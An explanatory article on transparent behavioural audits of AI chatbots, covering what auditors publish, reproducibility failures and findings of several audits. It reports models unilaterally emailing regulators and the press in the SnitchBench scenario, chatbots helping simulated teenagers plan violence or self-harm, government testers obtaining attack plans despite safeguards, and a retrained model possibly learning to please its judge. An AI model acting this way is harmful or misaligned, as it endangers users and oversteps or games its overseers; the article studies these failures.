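# Transparent behavioural audits of AI: what published code, prompts and metrics can show, and what they cannot

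## What is a transparent behavioural audit?

A behavioural audit of an AI system is a systematic test of what the system does. The auditor sends the system inputs chosen in advance, records the outputs and scores them. The audit is transparent if the auditor also publishes the code, inputs, outputs, scoring rules and results, so that others can check the work. Much of the method's appeal is that the auditor needs no help from the company that built the system.

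### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines. (The example and its numbers are invented.) She writes a prompt set of 200 questions. A prompt is the text that a user, or here the auditor, sends to the system. Question 17 is "I take warfarin and my back is killing me. Can I have ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so a decent answer has to mention that risk.

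The model usually receives more than her question. In a consumer app, the company adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user never sees, perhaps about tone or when to recommend a doctor. Programs query a model through the developer interface (API), and those requests do not include the app's system prompt by default. The auditor therefore has to choose between the API, where a script can ask thousands of questions overnight, and the app, which is what patients use.

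Testing a chatbot through its API instead of its app does affect the result. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, covering seven systems and nine standard tests. They opened a fresh chat for every question and sent the matching requests within seconds of each other. Answers from the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as big as the one between GPT 5.3 and its successor, GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulating copies of the hidden system prompts to the API requests did not reliably close the gap. Companies don't reveal which version of a model answers in the app, so part of the gap may come from a different model rather than from the software around it. The cause hardly matters to an auditor. An error of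 three or four points is tolerable if her chatbot fails 40% of the time, but it could obscure the finding if the chatbot fails only 2% of the time.

Some chatbots have no developer interface that an outsider can use. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how to audit them either by typing questions into the real chatbot by hand or by building a copy and querying it with a program. Querying a copy is faster and allows many more prompts, but the copy may not behave like the original. The framework's minimum safeguard is a small manual audit of the real chatbot for comparison.

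In reply to prompt 17, the chatbot says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days if taken with food, but doesn't mention bleeding. The auditor sends the same question in a new chat, with nothing else changed, and gets a clear warning. Language models typically choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and a single reply is poor evidence of how often something happens. She therefore sends every prompt five times (Wang and colleagues also used five runs). The chatbot answers prompt 17 correctly four times and incorrectly once.

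A judge, which can be a person or a model, labels each reply using a written rule for what counts as wrong. Here, a reply passes if it mentions the bleeding risk or tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. With a thousand replies to read, auditors often use a second language model as the judge and check a portion of its labels themselves. Wang and colleagues did this with a small OpenAI model, reviewed 1,280 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 98.7% of them. Most of their questions had a correct answer to compare against, though, and a judge has far more room for error when deciding whether medical advice is harmful.

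Each labelled reply becomes a row in a table:

| Prompt | Run | Channel | Reply, in brief | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | consumer app | Fine for a few days, take with food | fail |
| 17 | 2 | consumer app | Avoid it, bleeding risk, ask a pharmacist | pass |

Running 200 prompts five times each produces 1,000 rows. If 80 are labelled as failures, the auditor reports a failure rate of 8%. This is an aggregate metric, a summary figure computed from many labelled replies.

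A good deal gets lost on the way to that figure. Sixteen questions that the chatbot gets wrong every single time would produce 8%, and so would 80 questions that it gets wrong once in five. The first chatbot has a few fixed blind spots, which someone could list and repair, and the second is a bit unreliable over a wide area. A second metric tells them apart: test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same prompt receive the same label. Five runs make ten possible pairs. For prompt 17, with one failure and four passes, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. Averaged over the whole prompt set, the first chatbot would score 100% and the second 84%. (On this measure too, Wang and colleagues found the API slightly ahead of the apps, by 2.1 points.)

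Everything so far needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access would let the auditor inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and its activations, the values it computes while producing a reply. Without white-box access, she can show that the chatbot failed on prompt 17 but can only guess why. Wang and colleagues also had only black-box access, and they decline to attribute the gap they found to any one hidden part of the app.

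### Three sources of knowledge about a model

Most people who choose an AI system rely on other people's reports instead of testing it. These reports usually come from the developer, a contracted evaluator or an outsider.

Developers publish model cards and system cards, which accompany a release and describe the tests the company ran. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 such release reports and 248 sources published after release, the great majority of them by third parties. The team scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from how the team gathered its sources. They found third-party papers by searching for each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, while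 a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The scores also measure the amount of detail, not the quality of the test. Still, the developers the team interviewed gave reasons for thin reporting that have little to do with method. One said that such evaluations tend to happen when they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

Some facts are available only if the developer discloses them. An outsider cannot learn from any number of prompts how much electricity the training used, or how much the people who labelled the data earned. Only about 8% of the release reports covered that kind of labour at all.

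Contracted evaluators see more than the public does, under confidentiality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the case for this route: many safety details are legitimately secret, a company may use its riskiest system only in-house, and public testing can't reach either. They point to government institutes in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found problems which the developers then fixed. But by their own account the contracts are bespoke, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they know the arrangements well and also have a stake in their spread. (They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work with non-public access. The older and wider use of "audit",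 which includes outsiders, is the one that applies here.)

Outsiders have the least access and the most freedom to publish, but how much they publish varies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of mental-health conversations, provides its simulated transcripts, safety scores, prompts and code as free downloads. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), which covers users who mention suicidal thoughts, includes the full script and the instructions for the judge but offers the transcripts only on request. Anyone can repeat the second study's questions, but readers must request the transcripts before they can check its labels.

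### From housing testers to face classifiers

The method is much older than chatbots. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979), a report for the US housing department, describes how about 300 white and 300 Black testers sought homes advertised in the newspapers of 40 American metropolitan areas in May and June 1977. A white tester and a Black tester of the same sex, matched for age, appearance, income and family size, visited the same agent one after the other and asked for the same kind of home. Each then filled in a standard form out of the agent's sight, and the two could not discuss their visits until the work in their area was over. Because everything else was held equal, the researchers attributed any systematic difference in treatment to race.

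Across 3,264 of these paired visits, the main index, housing availability, put discrimination at 27% in rentals and 15% in sales. The chance of encountering discrimination grows with each agent visited. If 27% of rental agents discriminate, a Black applicant who visits four of them has a 72% chance of meeting at least one who discriminates (1 − 0.73⁴).

The report had problems that AI auditors will recognise. Its estimate for one metropolitan area was 30%, but the true value could lie anywhere from 3% to 57%. The estimates also differed from those in a preliminary release the year before because the analysts had changed how they scored ambiguous visits, not because the agents had behaved differently.

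Researchers ran the same kind of test on employers by sending equivalent résumés instead of people, one under the name Emily and the other under the name Lakisha. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the technique on internet platforms. They admired how simple the results were. Audit studies often ended up in court, so they tended to report simple percentages that "even a lawyer or judge can understand". They argued that reading a platform's code could not replace an audit, because software of that size is too complicated to interpret by reading, and a harmful pattern may appear only when the code runs on particular data.

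Sandvig and colleagues described five designs: inspect the code, gather ordinary users' experiences, query the platform by script ("scraping"), have programs pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people as testers. Most scripted chatbot audits are scraping or sock-puppet audits. The researchers preferred recruited people, mainly because they feared that automated querying broke US computer-crime law, and they called for "regulation toward auditability", including an exception to that law for audits in the public interest. They also saw that the target had changed. The housing study estimated how common discrimination was across a whole market rather than by particular landlords, while an audit of a search engine examines one company. That makes it more like investigative reporting, and the company is likely to fight back.

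The best-known audit of this kind went after three companies at once. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, had a dermatologist settle each person's skin type, and ran the pictures through the developer interfaces of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese firm. Their error rates were:

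| Classifier | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column might reasonably have bought any of the three products. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but well over half of each product's errors. Some of the African portraits were of poorer quality, which could have explained the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. They did not claim that skin colour itself was the cause. The training data might equally have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting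 gender, and they could not tell from outside.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three named companies' products in August 2018 to see whether the publicity had led to improvements. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group. Publicity probably contributed to the improvements, but the first audit had not measured Amazon or Kairos, so the comparison can't show how much they had improved over the same period without being named.

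### Why publish the evidence

The main argument for transparency is that readers don't have to trust the auditor. In the warfarin example, a sceptic or the chatbot's maker can download the 1,000 rows and recompute the 8%. They can read the reply to prompt 17 and decide whether "fail" was fair, or apply a stricter rule and see how much the figure changes. An auditor with a grudge against the company, or a contract with its rival, can do little to prevent these checks once the files are published.

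The files don't establish that the 200 questions resemble what patients ask, that the auditor didn't first try three other prompt sets and discard the ones with uninteresting results, or that the app still behaves as it did on the day of the test. How much the published evidence proves depends on the claim. One saved reply, if it is genuine, proves that the chatbot can tell someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen. The claim that 8% of real patients' questions get such an answer needs far more evidence, most of it from outside the files.

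## What must an auditor publish for others to check the result?

A sceptic can recompute the auditor's 8% for the medicines chatbot from her saved replies and labels. He can also re-run the audit by sending the auditor's 200 prompts to the same chatbot and scoring the new replies. Or he can re-test her claim by asking about medicines in his own words, in another format or with another model.

Recomputing the auditor's results reveals errors in arithmetic and, if the checker can read the chatbot's replies, in labelling. It costs almost nothing and still works after the company has retired the model. Re-running the auditor's prompts shows whether the chatbot still behaves as recorded. Re-testing with the checker's own prompts shows how much the finding depends on the auditor's questions. Re-testing requires the fewest published files, but the checker needs to know exactly what the auditor counted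 as a failure.

### The ten items

| Item | Error that stays hidden without it | Check that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, word for word | Leading or lopsided questions | re-run |
| Model name and exact version | A re-run that went to a different model | re-run |
| Dates | A change to the model halfway through the audit | re-run |
| Settings, such as randomness and maximum reply length | Replies that hit the length limit before they reached the warning | re-run |
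| System prompt | Instructions that provoked the behaviour | re-run |
| Raw replies | Wrong labels, blank replies | recompute |
| Judge's instructions | A "failure" broader or narrower than the headline suggests | all three |
| Labels, one per reply | A few bad prompts that cause most of the failures | recompute |
| Analysis code | Bugs and unstated weighting | recompute |
| Exclusions | A rate that depends on which replies the auditor dropped | recompute |

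If an auditor leaves out an item, anyone checking the result has to guess it, and a mismatch between the two figures then proves little. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024, all of which reported experiments with language models. These papers weren't audits, but they used the same methods. Eight never named the model. Only 29 gave the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Thirty-five came with no code or data, and another 15 came with packages too incomplete to fix.

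The team managed to re-run five of the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, but couldn't fully reproduce the original figures for any of them. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. The team never got above 56% in 15 new runs. But the paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to pick one. Nobody can now tell whether the original figure is wrong or the two teams tested different models.

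Conference reviewers had certified some of these packages as complete and reusable. When Angermeir and colleagues tried them a year later, half of the certified packages did not meet that standard. Most studies lack even the weaker badge that certifies only that files are available. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found it on 33 of 177 studies that used language models.

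An auditor must publish the exact text of the prompts, because a recipe for generating them may not produce the same ones again. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, repeated some tests from HELM, a public evaluation suite from Stanford. In one case the same recipe selected different questions because the data-processing software had started to return rows in another order. The auditor must also publish the model's replies. On another test, they found that one model's official replies were blank and had scored zero, which only someone with the replies could notice. The code is needed too, because the software that runs a test can change the score. Two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test were 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from that software.

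Excluding cases from an audit can change its headline figure substantially. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent 1,200 harmful requests to VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They recorded no final answer in more than a third of cases, and 18.3% of the answers they did record were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe lowers the rate to 11.7%, which would make the model look much safer to a reader who saw only that figure. Latif and colleagues report both figures and warn that a missing answer isn't a refusal.

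### Releases without the replies

Many auditors publish only part of their materials. An aggregate-only release contains summary figures, and usually code, but no individual replies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published one for *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*. They studied assistants that keep notes about a user across conversations, using models from six companies. They tampered with the records of which notes were still valid and measured how much worse the answers became. Their public package includes the code, prompt templates, configurations and summary results. It omits the licensed text behind the questions, the filled-in prompts, the individual answers and the records of how they settled disputed labels. They state that the release "does not permit full case-level reruns".

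The tampering cut correct answers by an average of 27.55 percentage points, according to the automatic scorer. But when Liu and colleagues compared the scorer with more careful judgements on 96 answers from one source of questions, the two agreed on only 60. They also sent 30 untampered questions a second time, and nine of the answers switched between right and wrong. A smaller set of cases with more careful scoring also showed large drops, so the direction of the finding is probably right, but its size is uncertain. Outsiders can't read the 36 disputed answers to see what the scorer got wrong.

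*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) tests a multi-stage language-model system on records from the US consumer-finance regulator. Its package similarly excludes the prompts, replies and underlying records by design, though readers can still verify its counts, metrics and error margins.

In the VibeThinker study, Latif and colleagues also trained the model to be safer, and report that unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Anyone can recompute those figures from the 6,400 saved labels. However, Claude Opus 4.8 assigned both the labels and the rewards used in training, so the retrained model might have learned to produce replies that this particular judge scores well. Testing this would require giving the same replies to a different judge, but the saved records for this comparison omit the text of the replies. The repository does include saved replies from tuning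 and evaluation runs. Latif and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't treat their own trials with other judges as independent confirmation.

Auditors often have decent reasons for withholding replies. Privacy is a strong reason when the prompts contain real people's complaints or medical histories, because a model's replies tend to repeat the details, but it's a weak one in most scripted audits, where the auditor made up the users. Licences are harder to get around. Liu and colleagues had no right to redistribute the texts their questions came from, and an answer can quote its source at length. An auditor in that position can at least publish each question's identifier, so that someone with access to the source can rebuild the prompt. Some auditors also withhold material to keep a test usable or to keep dangerous content out of circulation.

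Cost is the least convincing reason for not publishing the replies. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that the replies already exist when an audit ends, so the auditor only has to convert, check and upload them. A small team may not have time for that. But if the auditor doesn't publish them, every checker has to buy new ones. Angermeir and colleagues capped their spending at $500 per study and had to leave out part of one study as a result. Where licences or fears about leaked test questions rule out full publication, the paper on item-level data suggests releasing the data after a fixed delay or only to verified researchers. Either option would have let someone re-judge the VibeThinker replies.

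### Ten dollars and a public repository

SnitchBench shows what an outsider can do with a fuller release. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 said the model might report its users to the authorities if it saw evidence of wrongdoing and had instructions to take initiative. Theo Browne, a developer, built SnitchBench to find out whether other companies' models would do the same. The test gives each model the role of a company's internal logging assistant, documents about a drug maker hiding deaths in a clinical trial, and tools such as email. A second model reads the logs and marks any attempt to contact the government or the press. When the models had email and were told to act boldly, they contacted the government 77.8% of the time and the media 18.9% of the time.

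Browne published the code, the system prompts, the documents and the judge's instructions. In *How often do LLMs snitch?* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes downloading the code and cutting it down to one scenario and three models, because the full set could cost around $10. The code ran, though he hit a rate limit on Claude Opus 4, and he posted the logs. He didn't run Browne's judge on the new replies, so he didn't produce a new percentage.

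He then rebuilt the test in his own command-line tool, copying Browne's system prompt and linking to the same four documents. His email tool only simulated sending. Claude Opus 4 wrote to the US drug regulator, the FDA. DeepSeek-R1 wrote to the FDA, ProPublica and the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's o4-mini also raised the alarm, but only with the drug company's own compliance officer and general counsel. Browne instructs the judge to ignore internal emails, so this reply would have counted as doing nothing. In Browne's results, o4-mini contacted the government in just over a quarter of runs, one of the lowest rates he found. A reader who hadn't seen the judge's instructions could easily conclude that o4-mini usually stays silent.

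Willison noticed that he had changed the test only after writing up his results. Browne shows a model each document in turn, but Willison had loaded all four at once. He could spot the difference because he had Browne's code to compare with. The change meant that his version was not a strict re-run, and with one conversation per model it couldn't have confirmed or refuted the 77.8% anyway. His results are existence proofs, which document that a model behaved in a certain way but not how often it does so.

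The system prompt was the most useful file. Willison attributed the whole result to one passage in it, which tells the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedure. He argued that most decent models will send the email if given that instruction, evidence of a crime and an email tool, and he called the exercise play-acting. He didn't try the test without the passage, so his explanation is an informed guess, but anyone can check it by deleting those few lines from Browne's files and rerunning the test.

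### What the folder leaves out

Even with all ten items, readers can't tell whether the auditor discarded other prompt sets, or decided to count blank replies as failures only after seeing how many there were. Pre-registration guards against this. Before sending the first prompt, the auditor files a dated plan with a public registry. The plan gives the prompt set, the number of runs, the rule for a pass, the treatment of blank replies and the figure she will report as her main result. She can still depart from the plan later, but readers will be able to see the change.

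*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the abilities of AI systems, had its plan registered on the Open Science Framework. The plan covered which papers would count, how to fill in missing values and several of the main figures, and the paper has a section on deviations from it. According to the paper, the plan's time stamp is earlier than the preprint. To check for hindsight, a reader would need to compare the time stamp with the day the researchers first saw their results.

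*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a pre-registration and reporting protocol for AI evaluations. Two of the co-authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. But pre-registration doesn't guarantee that a study measures the right thing, as *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out, and no protocol can change that. For example, an auditor could follow her registered plan exactly and still test a model on 200 questions that no patient would ask.

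The folder may also say nothing about the auditor herself. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report cover six kinds of context:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
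- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and where to send corrections

The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. Staufer and colleagues drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies.

They then scored 20 reports on leading models, published from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside evaluators, giving each feature 0, 1 or 2 points. The points reward disclosure alone, so a report that had no review gets full marks for review if it states this and explains why. The reports were fairly good at disclosing what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but poor at disclosing access and resources (0.35) and how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three disclosed anything about this last feature, and those mostly described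 the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None of the 20 stated when its findings would expire.

The interviews suggest why so much is missing. Some report writers were short of time, or thought the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work. People in the field judge evaluators mostly by reputation, which may be enough for specialists who know one another but doesn't help a newcomer or a regulator. The rules don't require much more disclosure. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only two about access.

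An audit card takes time to fill in, and readers can't easily verify what it says. But an outsider with an ordinary account can complete most of it in a few sentences, giving her name and training, her funder and what she spent, and stating that she had only black-box access. Other templates overlap with this one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to give enough context for readers to judge how far a result applies elsewhere.

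### Shared formats and public logs

Comparing two audits takes days of reformatting if the auditors organise their files differently. To avoid this, Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever, a standard file format with a public database on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they queried and through what channel, the settings, and how to interpret the score, including whether higher is better. An optional second file holds the prompts and replies. Converters translate the output of three common testing programs, HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness and Inspect, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody can alter a record once the database has accepted it, and corrections are added separately. The database includes both of the conflicting LLaMA scores.

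By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. Researchers have already used it to study how quickly tests become too easy for models, and Batzner and colleagues estimate that regenerating its contents would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the paper on item-level releases, focuses on models' replies and holds more than 10.7 million from 444 models. Both collections consist mainly of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. An audit like the medicines one would fit the format, but the collections contain few similar audits.

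A shared format can't supply information that nobody recorded. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) built a public website on top of Every Eval Ever that shows what information each result lacks. They checked for the minimum settings needed to re-run a test, which for an ordinary test are the temperature and the maximum reply length. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one required field. The true figure could be lower, because some of the missing settings may be in paper appendices that the converters can't read. For 180 pairings of a model and a test, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. In these, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the required fields on average, and the developers none. The field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

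The site lists undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones and provides a way to correct each record, but it doesn't grade anyone. The EvalEval Coalition, the group of researchers that made the site, encourages developers to submit their own results. It is also working on a link with Hugging Face's main platform and talking to the British and American government institutes that test models.

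## What have audits with scripted questions found?

Fact-checkers, broadcasters, campaigners, academics, a security company and the US Congress's own investigators have all run scripted audits of AI systems since the start of 2025. Seven of these audits cover subjects from asylum support to bomb attacks. (Outsiders have also tested the medical advice in ChatGPT Health, chatbots' handling of Kremlin disinformation and their answers to voters.)

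The headline figures support different claims, although they look alike. Some show that a failure can happen, while others estimate how often it happens, which requires prompts that resemble real use. An auditor can use artificial prompts to show that one chatbot fails more often than another, as long as every chatbot gets the same prompts under the same conditions.

### News and public information

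*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports on chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity's staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some questions asked for simple facts, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. This schedule would give about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but on only 22 questions.

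Full Fact's team labelled answers by hand against their own benchmark answers, using five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency from day to day, and balance on civic questions. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The chatbots made more mundane mistakes, such as giving outdated figures or policies, or describing a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. One model failed to give a coherent answer.

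A test on a single day would have missed the inconsistency. Daily repetition reveals it but doesn't show its cause. An answer could change from wrong on Sunday to right on Monday because of chance, an update by the company or different web pages behind the reply.

Full Fact published the questions, the benchmark answers and its full analysis in an appendix. The benchmark answers are especially useful for checking the audit because they define what counted as correct. Someone who thinks Full Fact's account of asylum support is slanted can point to the sentence they dispute.

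In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reported a much larger test of how chatbots handle the news. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, scored more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

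That figure includes answers with problems other than factual errors. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The 20% is the relevant figure for a reader who only wants to know whether the facts are right. Broadcasters also have an interest in proper attribution, since the assistants draw on their journalism. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing.

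### Help with violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and advocacy group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test whether chatbots would help a teenager plan an attack. According to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*, researchers posed as 13-year-olds to ten widely used chatbots in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios in the United States and Ireland. The chatbots gave usable help in roughly 75% of responses and discouraged violence in about 12%.

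CCDH's own headline, in the summary that beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces, was instead that eight in ten chatbots were "regularly willing" to assist. This figure counts chatbots rather than replies, and it depends on how often a chatbot had to help before CCDH classed it as "regularly" willing. Of the other two, Anthropic's Claude responded to the growing risk by trying to steer the user away, while Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time but didn't reliably discourage the user. If CCDH had counted any help at all, it might have grouped My AI with the other eight.

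Some individual replies are alarming regardless of how often they occur. DeepSeek told a would-be attacker "Happy (and safe) shooting!" IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes seven cases in which Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, encouraged violence. These cases show that chatbots can give such replies, however typical the 18 scenarios were. Particle.news reports that companies responded to the findings with quick fixes, so the percentages describe the chatbots of late 2025.

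The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, went further in checking what the chatbots gave it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the platforms produced information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO still obtained the plans.

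In most audits, a judge reads a reply and decides whether it looks dangerous. GAO also checked that the information would work, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts, so its four results are unusually strong evidence that such failures can happen. They don't establish a failure rate of 100%, because GAO's testers worked for hours towards a plan and most users aren't trying to make one.

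GAO also acknowledges that the information wasn't new. It is concerned about speed, because the platforms assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would need to compare its testers with similar people working without a chatbot. It notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO's table of results identifies the platforms only as A, B, C and D, so readers can learn that all four failed but not which one produced which plan. Names wouldn't have allowed a ranking, because the platforms produced plans for different attacks. But anonymity puts less public pressure on companies to improve their products. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named in their audit of face classifiers released better versions within months, and publicity probably helped.

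### Parent-linked accounts for teenagers

In October 2026, CCDH ran another test with simulated teenagers, this time of the protections that OpenAI had promised to parents. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the researchers used four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They linked each one to a parent's account and left it unused for at least a day.

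From 13 to 16 October, the researchers used each account to ask the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation for each one. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful, including half of those about eating disorders.

The harmful replies included recommendations of ways to self-harm and a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which relays CCDH's announcement of its report, *Safety Not Found*. Some harmful replies also contained crisis resources, so a judge who passed every reply with a hotline number would have reported a lower share of harmful replies.

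The researchers then went back to the 71 tests whose answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each. Of these, 49 produced something harmful, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish teenager's account partway through, and the team counted the unfinished attempts as safe, which could only lower the total.

CCDH described this as the share of harmful responses doubling, but the 41% is the share of first answers that were harmful, while the 82% is the share of tests in which ChatGPT gave a harmful answer at any point. A long conversation offers many chances to do so. As Brinsa points out, neither figure measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer. CCDH deliberately chose difficult subjects, which was sensible because those are the subjects the safeguards are for.

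OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and objected that testers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. CCDH tested only ChatGPT, and inconsistency across products doesn't affect whether those 49 answers were harmful. It would be a good objection to a ranking of chatbots.

The parental alerts are harder to audit than the answers. OpenAI's system looks for signs that a teenager may come to harm, and trained reviewers then decide whether to contact the parent. The British and Irish parent accounts each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received nothing, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. The Irish account later received a second warning. None of the three warnings was about eating disorders.

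CCDH concluded that the system had failed to notify parents in almost all cases. This is fair if every worrying conversation should produce an alert. If one alert per family is enough, the system worked for two of the four families, but four families are far too few to estimate a rate.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, had just tested the same feature on a larger scale. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. They found that some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse with the new mode. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and published its full assessment.

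The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts overall. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

The two audits' results differ somewhat. According to Brinsa, the institute got alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history, whereas two of CCDH's accounts triggered one almost immediately. OpenAI may have changed the system between the tests, or its reviewers may have judged similar conversations differently. Nobody outside the company can see which conversations reached a reviewer. Together, the audits are decent evidence for parents that the absence of an alert from ChatGPT doesn't mean their child is fine.

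### Models against their developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited models against the rules that several developers publish for how their models should behave. A company can often answer an audit by rejecting the auditor's standard, but this is harder when the standard is its own. The minimum requirement was that a model should follow its developer's rules, as judged by the developer's own model.

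One audit took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to invent situations and write prompts that tested each rule. For OpenAI's rule that its models should be "rationally optimistic", for example, one situation involved a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1's own response broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

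The team kept 20 prompts per rule, or 2,360 in total, and checked a small random sample by hand. They sent each prompt to 16 models from six developers, for a total of 37,760 replies. They then used a judge model, given the rule and examples of following and breaking it, to label each reply as compliant or not.

When the rules, the replies and the judge all came from the same developer, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The scores changed little when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges, one from each company, which should reduce the effect of any leniency a model shows towards its own writing. All three judges could still miss the same problems.

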